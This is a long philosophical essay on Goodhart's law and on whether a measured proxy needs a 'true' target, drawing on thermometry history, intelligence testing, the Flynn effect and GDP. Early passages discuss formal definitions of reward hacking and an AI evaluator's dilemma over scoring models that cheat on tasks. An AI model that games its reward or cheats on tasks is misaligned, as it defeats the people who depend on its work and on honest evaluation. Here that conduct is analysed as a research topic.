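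Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. They describe a benign case in which the correlation fades but V still reaches its maximum, and show that normal distributions remain benign even when error and target are related, provided the target varies more than the error. They also construct a case in which large errors tend to go with a low V, so selecting on the proxy drives V to its minimum. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, take the developer's intent as the target. They argue that developers need to limit how far they optimise because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

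Like the earlier formal models, all of this work starts by assuming V, and its theorems would hold even if V were a function nobody had ever cared about.

### A definition that works in both directions

In machine learning, failures like the boat's are usually called reward hacking. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, opens with the boat and remarks that you know reward hacking when you see it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) had already proposed a formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and a reward function gives each policy an expected total reward. Two reward functions are hackable if some policy A has a higher expected total reward than some policy B under the first function but a lower one under the second.

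Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the proxy and the owner's values form an unhackable pair, because cleaning one more room that counts always makes up for a dirty kitchen. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

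But even the first proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose it tosses a coin, then cleans the attic on heads and nothing on tails. Its expected reward is 0.5 by both the proxy and the owner's values. If it cleans only the kitchen instead, it gets 0 by the proxy and 1 by the owner's values.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If the robot may use any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The proof is simplest for policies that can depend on everything that has happened so far. Take a policy that is best by both functions and one that is worst by both, and consider lotteries between them. Any other policy ties with one lottery by the first function and with one by the second. If these two lotteries have different odds, a lottery with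 odds halfway between them is better than the policy by one function and worse by the other, so the pair is hackable. In an unhackable pair, the odds must therefore always match, so the functions rank all policies alike. The result still holds if we consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible by the proxy. With a finite list of policies, however, there is always some safe proxy that differs from the target.

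The definition is symmetric because it only requires the two functions to rank A and B in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues call this "counter-intuitive", since they set out to distinguish a proxy from a true reward. A later paper, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), treats the definition as canonical and simply numbers the two functions.

So the formal definition of hackability doesn't depend on which reward function is called "true". If the CoastRunners score is hackable with respect to finishing, then finishing is hackable with respect to the score, and someone who wanted points could complain that a program trained to finish had thrown them away. By the theorem, even two owners of the same robot have hackable reward functions if one cares slightly more about the kitchen than the other does. Once random policies are allowed, hackability means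 little more than that two reward functions disagree, which doesn't show which one is right.

Skalse and colleagues recognise that their definition leaves something out. A policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward is usually no cause for concern, because a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. But that judgement depends on which function the robot learns from and which one people care about, and the definition specifies neither. They also define an asymmetric relation, simplification, in which one function ignores distinctions that the other makes. This doesn't identify the function people care about, since it might be the simpler one. Laidlaw's definition does give the proxy and the target different roles. A system hacks its reward when pursuing a proxy that suits one range of behaviour makes it do worse at the true objective outside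 that range. But he too takes the true objective as given.

### The mirror-image target

Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, raises a similar difficulty for Goodhart's law in *The reverse Goodhart problem*. For any target V and proxy U, define another target V′ = 2U − V. Suppose that U and V both start at 5, which makes V′ 5 as well, and that somebody then pushes hard on U:

| | Before | After |
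|---|---|---|
| U | 5 | 10 |
| V | 5 | 4 |
| V′ | 5 | 16 |

Whether the push did harm or good depends on whether the target is V or V′. It did harm by V, but it raised V′ by 11, more than twice the gain of 5 in the proxy U.

Past experience can't settle the matter, because whenever U equals V, V′ equals them both. We also can't dismiss V′ just because its definition mentions V, since V can equally be defined as 2U − V′. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's terms, replacing V with V′ only reverses the sign of the discrepancy, so wherever the proxy overestimates V, it underestimates V′.

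In an earlier post, *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong imagines a factory where U is the number of straight pieces of metal it makes and V is the number of real nails. V′, the mirror image of V, is twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, so it rises as the factory makes more useless metal. He concludes that if V and V′ are equally likely to be the target, the best choice is to keep maximising U, because U is their average. Anyone who wants to stop must think V is more likely than V′.

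Several people who commented on *The reverse Goodhart problem* objected that V′ is a cheat, because whoever chose U did so because it seemed to correlate with V, whereas Armstrong built V′ out of U afterwards. One commenter compares this to drawing the bullseye after firing the shot. A marksman who had been aiming at V′ all along would almost certainly have missed it too, in some other way. Another commenter points out that U and V may well diverge in extreme conditions, since only past experience connects them, but there is a reason to expect U and V′ to stay correlated, because U is part of V′.

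Armstrong answers that V and V′ are almost equally hard to define and have the same proxy. He thinks that if we expect optimising U to cause harm, we must know something about human values in particular. In a less contrived example of his, someone wants to maximise total welfare and uses the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy. Total welfare might then rise faster than the proxy, though one commenter expected average welfare to fall if anyone pursued the proxy to the extreme.

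The commenters have the stronger argument. They explain why we should expect failure when somebody wants V and picks U as a proxy for it, and why V, and not V′, has a claim to be the true target. Nobody at OpenAI wanted V′, which is twice the score minus the quality of the racing. But V has this claim only because people were aiming at it when they chose the proxy, and V′ would have had the claim if they had been aiming at V′ instead. In this modest sense, a "true target" doesn't require objective value.

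The reply helps less when people chose the proxy with different aims. Suppose the bank and the engineering faculty from the earlier example had chosen the mathematics test together, and coaching then improved the pupils' sums but harmed their reasoning. Each had its own target in mind, so we could not tell from the test's history whether it had failed.

### Cheating at tasks and marking ethics

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced a question of this kind in June 2026 when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

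An employer who wants the work done will count a cheat as a failure. But a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so this way of scoring may understate its ability. Someone worried about what a model could get away with may count a successful cheat as a sign of skill. The highest of METR's figures is more than twenty times the lowest, and we could not choose between them by timing the tasks more carefully. OpenAI's researchers could decide whether the boat had failed by remembering why they had picked the game, but people consult METR's figures for different reasons.

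The philosopher Travis LaCroix and the computer scientist Sasha Luccioni argue that experimenters have no suitable target to stipulate for ethics. A benchmark for recognising animals in photographs has right answers, because each photograph either shows a cat or doesn't. A benchmark for ethics would need right answers to moral questions, but they argue that no such ground truth is available. Its designers can record how some group of people answered, but if a program gives the same answers, that shows only that it agrees with those people, who may be wrong. LaCroix and Luccioni would prefer researchers to talk about values instead of ethics, and to say whose values they mean.

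Someone can accept much of this without denying that there are moral facts. A moral realist who writes an ethics test has only human judgement to rely on when filling in the answer key, but some such tests can still be useful. Suppose one program recommends torturing a dog for fun and another advises against it. Almost every moral view ranks the second program's advice higher, so a test made up of such questions could catch some failures without anyone having to decide which view is correct. It wouldn't help with euthanasia, on which those views disagree, and a program could get full marks without being ethical.

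## Thermometers before temperature was defined

Eighteenth-century thermometer makers also had no known correct values to check their instruments against. Nobody could define temperature except as how hot something is, yet the makers still found that some thermometers were worse than others. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, explains how in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, reproduce many of his figures.

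### The space between ice and steam

A simple thermometer is a glass tube containing liquid that rises as it warms. To give it a scale, the maker marks the liquid's level in melting ice as 0 and in boiling water as 100, then divides the distance between the marks into a hundred equal parts.

Each mark needs a fixed point, something that always happens at the same temperature. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained, in a passage quoted by NYU, that every workman kept his own standards "without any agreement or reference to one another". Ice and boiling water were an improvement, but water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and in a smooth, clean vessel it can get hotter than usual before it boils. People can detect such differences with an unmarked tube, for example by seeing that the liquid in it stops lower in boiling water on a mountain than in a valley. This only requires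 a liquid that rises as it gets warmer, which people can check roughly with their hands.

Measuring between the two marks was harder. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer in the same bath reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26, though all three agree at 0 and 100. Dividing the tube into equal parts assumes that the liquid expands equally for each degree, which can be true of at most one of the three. To test this for any of them, an experimenter would have to compare the liquid's volume with its temperature, which she can't measure without a thermometer she already trusts. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "relating to laws"), because testing the law that connects the liquid with the temperature requires values for both. In the notation used earlier, experimenters could read U, the height of the liquid, but couldn't observe V, the temperature.

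Jean-André De Luc, a scientist from Geneva, tried to get round this in 1772 by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water in an insulated vessel. The mixture should end up halfway between the two, which was 40 on his scale, where water boiled at 80. His thermometers read 38.6 with mercury, 37.8 with olive oil, 33.7 with alcohol and 19.2 with water. Because mercury came closest, he decided that nature had given it to us for making thermometers.

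The method works only if a given amount of water needs the same heat to warm it by one degree anywhere on the scale. The chemist John Dalton denied this in 1808. Like many people at the time, he thought heat was a fluid, called caloric. He reasoned that the mixed water shrinks slightly, has less room for caloric, and so ends up hotter than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy, who held a different theory of caloric, had argued in 1803 that it ends up colder. Deciding between them required measuring how much heat water needs at different temperatures, which itself required a thermometer. De Luc had no way of knowing it, but his assumption was nearly right. The heat needed per degree varies by only about one per cent between freezing and boiling.

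Other scientists preferred air. In 1802 Dalton and Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac found that all gases expand by the same fraction when they warm up by the same amount. This suggested that gases expand evenly, but they might all expand unevenly in the same way. In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace used the theory of caloric to argue that an air thermometer shows the true temperature. His calculation depended on forces that nobody could measure, between particles of caloric, a substance that does not exist.

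### Regnault's test

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault asked something more modest, which was whether thermometers of the same type agree with each other. He called this comparability. Mercury failed. A glass tube expands along with the mercury in it, and different kinds of glass expand differently, so the readings (in degrees Celsius) drifted apart at high temperatures:

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
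|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

Air did much better. Regnault filled two air thermometers to different densities, and their readings never differed by more than 0.29 degrees up to about 340 degrees. A thermometer filled with a sulphurous gas differed from the air thermometer by nearly 3 degrees by 320 degrees, so he did not recommend gases in general. He would use only air above 100 degrees.

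Regnault's two mercury thermometers read 360.5 and 354 in equally hot baths, so he could tell that at least one was wrong without knowing how hot the baths were. He had to assume only that nothing has more than one temperature at a time, which Chang calls the principle of single value. Chang thinks that neither logic nor experience can justify this principle, and that we accept it because we cannot regard anything that violates it as a real physical property. So people can discover that a metric has failed before they know the correct reading, as long as they are entitled to assume that there is only one.

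Regnault's test could rule out a type of thermometer whose instruments disagreed with each other, but it couldn't show that a type whose instruments agreed was accurate. Clocks that are all ten minutes slow would pass the same test. If alcohol thermometers had agreed among themselves as well as air thermometers did, he would have had two good types and no way to choose between them. He also relied on mercury thermometers, which he had just discredited, to measure the temperature of the air in the thin tubes of his apparatus. Chang thinks this was legitimate, because the tubes held little air and mercury thermometers work well enough at low temperatures.

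### Kelvin's scale and epistemic iteration

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, was dissatisfied even with a perfect air thermometer, since it would define temperature by the behaviour of one substance. He found an alternative in the theory of heat engines. An engine takes heat from a hot body, turns some of it into work and gives the rest to a cold body. Sadi Carnot had argued that all reversible engines, which are the best possible ones, do equally well between the same two temperatures, whether they run on steam, air or anything else. In the version that Thomson reached with James Joule in the 1850s, the ratio of the temperatures is the ratio of the heat taken in to the heat given up:

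T(hot) / T(cold) = Q(in) / Q(out).

If a reversible engine takes in 400 joules from a hot body and gives up 300 joules to a cold body at 300 kelvin, the hot body is at 400 kelvin.

Nobody can build such an engine, so Joule and Thomson instead forced gases through a porous plug and measured the cooling with mercury thermometers. An ideal gas, which would follow the absolute scale exactly, would not cool, so they could use the measured cooling to correct the air thermometer. The corrections were small, and Regnault's air thermometers had already been close to the absolute scale.

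Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. People start with an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. People first trusted thermometers because the readings mostly agreed with what their hands felt. But if you put one hand in cold water and the other in hot water, and then both in lukewarm water, the water will feel warm to one hand and cool to the other. A thermometer gives one reading, so we now trust it over our hands. The concept changes along with the instrument. "Hot" begins as a feeling, becomes a position in an order from cold to hot, then a number, and with Kelvin a number on a scale with a natural zero. We cannot say what temperature is without saying what counts as measuring it, and we cannot say what counts as measuring it without saying what temperature is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's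 *Measurement in Science*, this circle is vicious only for someone who insists on a starting point free of presuppositions. People can improve both answers together.

They may or may not have been closing in on something that was there all along. The physicist Ernst Mach thought that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until people choose a standard fluid. Realists about measurement reply that he cannot then explain what scientists mean by error, or why newer instruments tend to be more accurate. Isaac (2018), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, accepts that measurement involves such loops but argues that successful measurement still gives us limited, true knowledge of stable points in the world.

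Kelvin's work partly supports both sides. Nobody chose which of two bodies is hotter, or that all reversible engines working between the same two temperatures are equally efficient. But in 1848 Kelvin, then William Thomson, had proposed a different absolute scale, on which a unit of heat passing down through one degree does the same work at any temperature. Both scales put bodies in the same order and neither depends on a particular substance, but they differ in which temperature differences they count as equal. Physicists therefore discovered the order but partly chose the spacing. They had good reasons to keep the later scale, which makes the laws of heat simpler and fits the air thermometers they already had.

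### When the procedure is the concept

The physicist Percy Bridgman faced the thermometer makers' problem when measuring pressure at Harvard. He produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had reached before, at which every known gauge failed, so he had to devise new measures of pressure. In 1927 he wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", meaning the steps used to measure it. This view became known as operationalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman held that length measured with a ruler and length measured with light are strictly two concepts, and that we may call both "length" only because the numbers agree where both methods work.

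On this view, a mercury thermometer that reads 50 does not contradict an alcohol thermometer that reads 44, because they measure different quantities. The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that a method that defines its concept is automatically valid. The psychologist Edwin Boring, for example, said that intelligence is what the tests test. If "mathematics" likewise meant whatever the school district's test measures, the test would have kept measuring mathematics perfectly throughout the coaching.

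An operationalist can still object to a procedure that is too vague. Regnault got different readings from thermometers made with different types of glass, so "put mercury in a glass tube" does not define a single concept of temperature. But then the operationalist has to specify the glass, and it is hard to see where to stop adding details. The philosopher Carl Hempel feared that concepts of temperature would multiply endlessly, which would defeat the purpose of a unified science.

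Bridgman later admitted that his statement, taken out of context, went too far. More moderate defenders treat the procedure as only part of what a concept means. The philosopher Uljana Feest interprets the operationist psychologists this way, as using such definitions to specify a concept partially and provisionally. On this view, a measure can fail by conflicting with the rest of the concept.

This happened to the potter Josiah Wedgwood, who wanted to measure the heat of his kilns, which were hot enough to boil the mercury and melt the glass of an ordinary thermometer. He measured how much pieces of clay shrank when fired, and assumed that they shrank in proportion to the temperature. When he converted his scale to Fahrenheit, he got 21,877 degrees for his air furnace. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that Wedgwood's figures put the melting point of silver four and a half times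 higher than red heat. Anyone who had worked with silver crucibles, he argued, knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, and that this takes far too little extra fuel or draught to account for such a difference.

Daniell's objection relies on what people already knew about hot things, for instance that a steady fire heats a crucible steadily, so it does not need a rival thermometer. This is a good answer to Gillies, but accepting it means giving up operationalism's distinctive claim that the concept is nothing more than the procedure.

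### The official true value

Metrologists, who study measurement and maintain its standards, officially define a true value as one "consistent with the definition of a quantity". The definition comes from JCGM's *true quantity value*, an entry in the vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology. The entry's notes allow for the view that there is one true value, which nobody can know in practice, and for the view that there is a set of them, because no definition is ever complete. They also mention approaches in which metrologists drop the idea of a true value and check only whether measurement results are compatible with each other.

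Definitional uncertainty is the spread of values left by an incomplete definition. JCGM describes it as the smallest uncertainty that any measurement of the quantity can achieve in practice. Suppose someone asks for the temperature of a bedroom, and it is 18 degrees by the window and 21 near the ceiling. A better thermometer won't narrow the range, because the person hasn't specified where to measure. Specifying the middle of the room, a metre above the floor, would narrow it, but the time of day would still be unspecified. Still, a thermometer that reads 30 is wrong wherever in the bedroom the person meant.

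Metrologists still disagree about whether to define measurement uncertainty in terms of a true value. An introductory guide of 2023 described it as doubt about "the true value" of the quantity. Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *What is measurement uncertainty?*, object that most everyday quantities have no unique true value, and that uncertainty can be defined as the spread of values someone could reasonably attribute to the quantity. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record that its two working groups could not agree on a version of the new definition that left out the word "true". At a webinar, two thirds of the roughly 450 people who gave an opinion favoured it, though half also wanted more justification. The latest draft of the vocabulary keeps the old definition, and laboratories continue to find faulty thermometers despite the disagreement.

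### What would have to stand behind welfare

Researchers can measure welfare by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, asking them at random moments how they feel, or looking at their health and choices. These measures may disagree, as mercury and alcohol thermometers did. But Regnault could treat disagreement as a fault because he assumed that a bath has a single temperature. Two welfare measures that disagree might each be accurate about a different thing.

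That assumption worked for temperature because it rested on a regularity that no instrument maker had created. The makers adjusted their thermometers to match at two points, and the air thermometers then also matched at 150 and 300 degrees. A panel of wine judges who train together until they give the same scores would pass a version of Regnault's test, but perhaps only because they have adjusted to each other. To show that welfare is like temperature, we would want separately developed measures to agree about lives that nobody had used to adjust them, and we would want some condition of the person that explains the agreement. The psychologist Denny Borsboom similarly argues that a psychological test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results.

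Hedonists think that pleasure and pain could play this part. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter" that would record a person's pleasure from moment to moment. In 1988 the philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a more complicated candidate. People need things such as friendship, health and control over their own lives, and under the right conditions the things that satisfy these needs tend to support one another. Boyd identifies goodness with this self-sustaining cluster. He thinks people can learn about it much as scientists learn about nature, improving their moral standards without knowing where the improvement will end. Such a cluster can be real without having exact boundaries, so goodness as Boyd defines it might not settle some comparisons.

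Others doubt that there is one thing to find. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt think concepts such as poverty have too many aspects to measure on a single scale, so researchers need several measures, chosen to suit their purposes and values. Anna Alexandrova argues that whether a measure of well-being is valid depends partly on ethical considerations. If she is right, agreement between instruments could not alone establish that such a measure is valid.

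Alexandrova's point seems to me the harder one for a hedonist to answer. Suppose somebody built Edgeworth's hedonimeter and every copy agreed to three decimal places. We would have discovered a real quantity, but a mother who hoped her son would have a good life could still ask whether that quantity was what she had hoped for. The same question can arise about temperature. On a windy day a thermometer may correctly read minus 5 and still be a poor guide to how long a child can safely play outside without gloves.

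## Intelligence tests: what if the thing measured does not exist

The thermometer on that windy day at least measures something real, but psychologists can't assume that an intelligence test does. After the American army tested its recruits in the First World War, psychologists calculated that the average adult had a "mental age" of about fourteen, which alarmed the public. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Lippmann (1922) warned that because the results are numbers, people easily mistake an intelligence test for something like a foot rule. He wrote that we have learned to isolate length, whether in an army of soldiers or in a heap of bricks, but he thought an intelligence test was a quite different sort of measure.

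*Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (Boring, 1923) defines intelligence as what the tests test, but only as a starting point until further observation allows psychologists to extend the definition. Boring noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and decided that the tests share a "common factor", which he compared to the power that drives different machines. Some competent army surgeons had scored badly, and he suggested that they had less power and so had taken longer to learn their profession. That is a guess about the surgeons' past, and it could be false, so by this point he must have meant more by "intelligence" than a score.

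### The demand that the attribute exist

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is valid only if a real attribute causes the differences in scores. This is one of the strongest statements that a target must exist. On this view, if nothing about people corresponds to the word "intelligence", no test measures it, however useful the scores may be. In *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Borsboom (2017) argues that it makes no sense to speak of measuring something that does not exist. He cannot see how a test could measure people's attitude to nuclear energy if there were no such things as attitudes.

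He asks for a cause because correlations are too easy to find. The loudness of thunder may correlate perfectly with the brightness of lightning, but measuring the thunder does not measure the lightning. Height and weight correlate at about 0.8, but a bathroom scale does not measure height.

Borsboom requires only that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their scores. He does not claim that an individual's intelligence causes her score. Other things may cause differences in scores too, so a valid test can be imprecise, or biased against women. In his view, a test is valid if it measures the attribute at all, and how well it does so is a separate question.

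Most psychologists had learned a different account. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) covers tests for which no single outcome can serve as the standard. The tester has a theory about the attribute, called a construct, and the theory predicts how scores should relate to other things. The test has construct validity to the extent that those predictions hold. One of the paper's examples is a personality scale built by comparing psychiatric patients diagnosed as psychopathic with other people. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone also scored high on it, as did professional actors. Nobody would define the attribute by membership in either group, but clinicians with even a rough theory of it could predict that both would score high.

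Cronbach and Meehl, like Chang, compare this process with the history of the thermometer. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because it agreed with teachers' opinions of their pupils. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists would look for an explanation in his study habits or in the teachers.

Borsboom objects that psychological theories are too loose for this. A theory in which intelligence correlates positively with general knowledge and negatively with criminality does not pick out intelligence, because many other attributes fit the same description. Cronbach and Meehl admit the looseness and expect research to reduce it. They also describe two researchers, one of whom means overt assault by "aggressiveness" while the other includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second researcher that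 a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

Kane (2013) argues in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* that we validate a proposed interpretation or use of the scores, not the test itself. More ambitious claims require more evidence. A school that uses a test to decide who needs extra help needs less evidence than a psychologist who says the test measures an inborn capacity.

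Borsboom replies with a test that asks people to write down a number between 70 and 130. He interprets the answers as measuring no psychological attribute. This interpretation is well supported, even though the test is obviously invalid. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek criticizes psychologists for using the word "validity" for two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether people should use it.

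Measurement and prediction can even require different tests. To measure a single attribute, a psychologist wants questions whose answers correlate, because they all depend on that attribute. To predict who will finish a training course, she wants each question to add new information, so she prefers answers that correlate with each other as little as possible. Borsboom sees no reason why a test meant for prediction must measure anything. His demand for a real attribute therefore applies to anyone who says "this test measures intelligence", but not to a college that only wants to predict which applicants will graduate.

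### A true score for any test at all

Psychologists already have something they call a true score, which sounds like the target. In classical test theory, the theory behind most reports of a test's reliability, a person's true score is the average score she would get if she took the same test over and over again. Real people remember their answers and get tired, so Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, who set out the theory in 1968, borrowed a thought experiment. Somebody asks a Mr Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, washes his brain, and asks him again, many times. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, his average answer approaches his true score. In symbols, with X for the score on one occasion and E for the average over imagined repetitions,

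true score = E(X), and error = X − E(X).

The errors average out to zero because of how the theory defines them, whatever the test is about.

Borsboom uses a nonsense test to show how little it takes to have a true score. The examiner asks whether you would like to be a military leader, gives you an arithmetic problem and asks whether you are over six feet tall. The examiner then adds up the answers and multiplies the total by the number of letters in your name. You have a true score on this test, probably a very reliable one, since your name and height hardly change.

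The true score can also be wrong when a test is valid. Suppose a test for Alzheimer's disease makes only random errors and detects the disease in 80 per cent of the people who have it. If a positive result scores 1 and a negative result scores 0, a patient with the disease has a true score of 0.8, even though the correct score for her is 1.

So a test's true score can't be the target the test should track. In the school district, the teachers' coaching would have raised the pupils' true scores along with their actual scores, because a coached pupil would do better in every imagined repetition of the test.

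### One cause or many abilities that help each other

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Psychologists have since found positive correlations among nearly all mental tests, even ones as different as vocabulary and puzzles with shapes. Spearman proposed that performance on every test depends partly on a general factor, g, and partly on something specific to that test. In this model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their correlations with g, so tests that correlate 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 with g will correlate 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42 with each other.

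A researcher can also work backwards from those three correlations. She can calculate 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64 and take the square root to get 0.8, the first test's correlation with g, without observing g. Three tests are too few to check the model, because it can fit almost any three positive correlations, but with four or more the model may not fit. Psychologists usually have to add narrower factors, such as verbal and spatial ability.

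Even a perfect fit would not show that g causes anything. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a psychologist can regard factors as "real dimensions" of people, which takes a lot of proof, or as a convenient way to describe how scores vary. Han van der Maas and his colleagues showed in 2006 that the same correlations could arise without a common cause. In their mutualism model, each ability grows towards a limit set by the person's resources for it, and growth in one ability helps the others grow. For example, a child who knows more words can follow more explanations, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean.

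With only two abilities, x and y, which have limits K and L and help each other to a degree m, growth stops when

x = K + my and y = L + mx.

Let m be 0.2. A child whose limits are both 10 ends up with 12.5 in each ability. Another child, with a limit of 13 for vocabulary and 10 for reasoning, reaches about 15.6 in vocabulary and 13.1 in reasoning, although her reasoning limit is the same as the first child's. If the two limits vary equally and independently across many children, the correlation between the finished abilities is 2m/(1 + m²), or about 0.38. When many abilities help each other equally, every correlation is the same, and Spearman's model fits perfectly even though nothing in the children corresponds to g.

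Correlations from a single moment can't easily separate the two accounts, but the accounts predict different patterns of growth. Rogier Kievit and colleagues (2017) tested the vocabulary and reasoning of 785 people aged 14 to 25 on two occasions. Those who began with better vocabulary gained more in reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary, as mutualism predicts. However, geneticists have found that many of the same genetic differences affect performance on quite different tests. This fits with g being a real cause, but mutualism can explain it too, since a gene that helps one ability will indirectly help the others.

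The evidence for the correlations is overwhelming, and scores help to predict results at school and at work. But this evidence does not establish that a single quantity in people produces the correlations. The studies of growth give some reason to doubt that one does, though a weak common cause and abilities strengthening one another could both contribute.

### When scores rose for most of a century

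Test publishers give each new edition of an IQ test to a sample of the public and set that sample's average score at 100. In the 1980s James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, showed that new samples kept doing better than old ones on the same questions. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek (2015) pooled results from 31 countries and estimated a gain of about 2.8 points a decade between 1909 and 2013. Over fifty years that adds up to about 14 points, almost one standard deviation (15 points).

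In some countries the rise has since reversed. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found that scores rose among Norwegian conscripts born up to about 1975 and then fell among those born later. They found the same pattern when they compared brothers, so a change in which families were having children can't be the whole explanation.

If we project the rise backwards, the average adult of a century ago would score about 70 today, roughly where psychologists begin to consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. Flynn found this absurd, and in 1987 he concluded that IQ tests measure something with only a weak causal link to intelligence.

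Boring's definition, taken literally, makes that conclusion contradictory. If intelligence is what the tests test and people now do better on the tests, then people have become more intelligent.

If g is a real cause, however, scores could well rise while g stays the same. If only g had risen, scores should have risen most on the tests that depend on it most. But between 1947 and 2002 American children gained about 24 points on a test of similarities and only about 2 on arithmetic, which also depends heavily on g. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2004) compared generations in five sets of data and also found that a rise in the underlying factors could not explain all the gains. Flynn's own explanation is that people have learned to classify things as scientists do. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, a child in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, whereas a child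 today says that both are mammals and gets more marks. The test may still be valid among children of the same age today, but it is misleading when used to compare them with their great-grandparents.

Cronbach and Meehl would look at what else should have changed. If intelligence is supposed to help people learn a trade faster, but people learn trades no faster than before, either the test or the theory is wrong. They let a researcher revise either one, provided she then checks the revision against new data.

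On the mutualism account, there may be no single quantity that rose or fell. The reported gain is 13 points if we weight the two tests equally, but about 4 if we give arithmetic nine-tenths of the weight. Economists have the same trouble with any index that combines several goods. But since both scores rose, performance on these tests improved under any positive weighting.

Kane's question about use matters most when a life depends on the score. In 2002 the US Supreme Court ruled that states may not execute people with intellectual disability, and courts consider IQ, among other evidence, when deciding who qualifies. Suppose a prisoner scores 74 on a test with twenty-year-old norms. If the public has been gaining three points a decade, he would score about 68 against people today. Some courts make this correction and others refuse. The old norms are wrong for this purpose whatever g turns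 out to be, because the diagnosis compares him with people today.

### What a coached score has failed to do

Suppose a selective school admits children by an intelligence test. A tutor drills a boy in number puzzles until his score rises from 112 to 120, but the drilling does not improve his reading, arithmetic or later marks. Cronbach and Meehl, following the psychologist Harold Gulliksen, count such a result against the test as a measure of intellectual functioning. If the coaching had also improved his schoolwork, they would count the higher score in the test's favour.

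If g is a real cause, the tutor has presumably raised the boy's score without raising his g, so the score now overstates it. Borsboom could still call the test valid, since differences in g may still cause most of the differences between children's scores. If g is only a summary of many abilities, the objection is that the score rose eight points when at most one narrow skill improved.

If intelligence does not exist, the test was not measuring it before the tutor coached the boy, so the coaching cannot have made the test a worse measure of it. The school can still complain, because it used the score to predict who would cope with its lessons, and the score now predicts this less well. That prediction can be checked against the boy's marks, which exist whether or not intelligence does.

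Something similar happens with programs that promise to train working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme (2016) pooled 87 publications on such training. People got better at memory tasks like the ones they had practised, but there was no convincing evidence that they got better at reasoning, reading or arithmetic. A customer who bought the training to do better at work has reason to complain, even without a theory of intelligence.

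The case is harder when a tutored pupil gets a higher test score and better marks in mathematics but improves in nothing else. The school can be satisfied with his progress in mathematics. If g is a real cause, there is a further fact about whether he has become more intelligent, and we may not be able to tell from his marks. If g is only a summary, there may be nothing left to find out once we know that his mathematics has improved and his other abilities have not.

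## GDP and social welfare: many targets and no agreed way to combine them

Gross domestic product (GDP) is roughly the market value of what a country produces in a year. Unlike intelligence, whose existence psychologists can doubt, this production clearly exists, and statisticians measure its value fairly well. People usually complain that GDP fails to capture welfare. That is a failure only if somebody relied on GDP to track welfare and a country's welfare is definite enough to track.

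### What GDP was built to measure

In 1932, during the Great Depression, the US Senate asked for figures on national income. According to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's history, *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), Senator Robert La Follette wanted the government to spend its way out of the Depression, but nobody had enough information to decide where the money should go. The economist Simon Kuznets managed the work, which reached the Senate in January 1934 as the US Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934).

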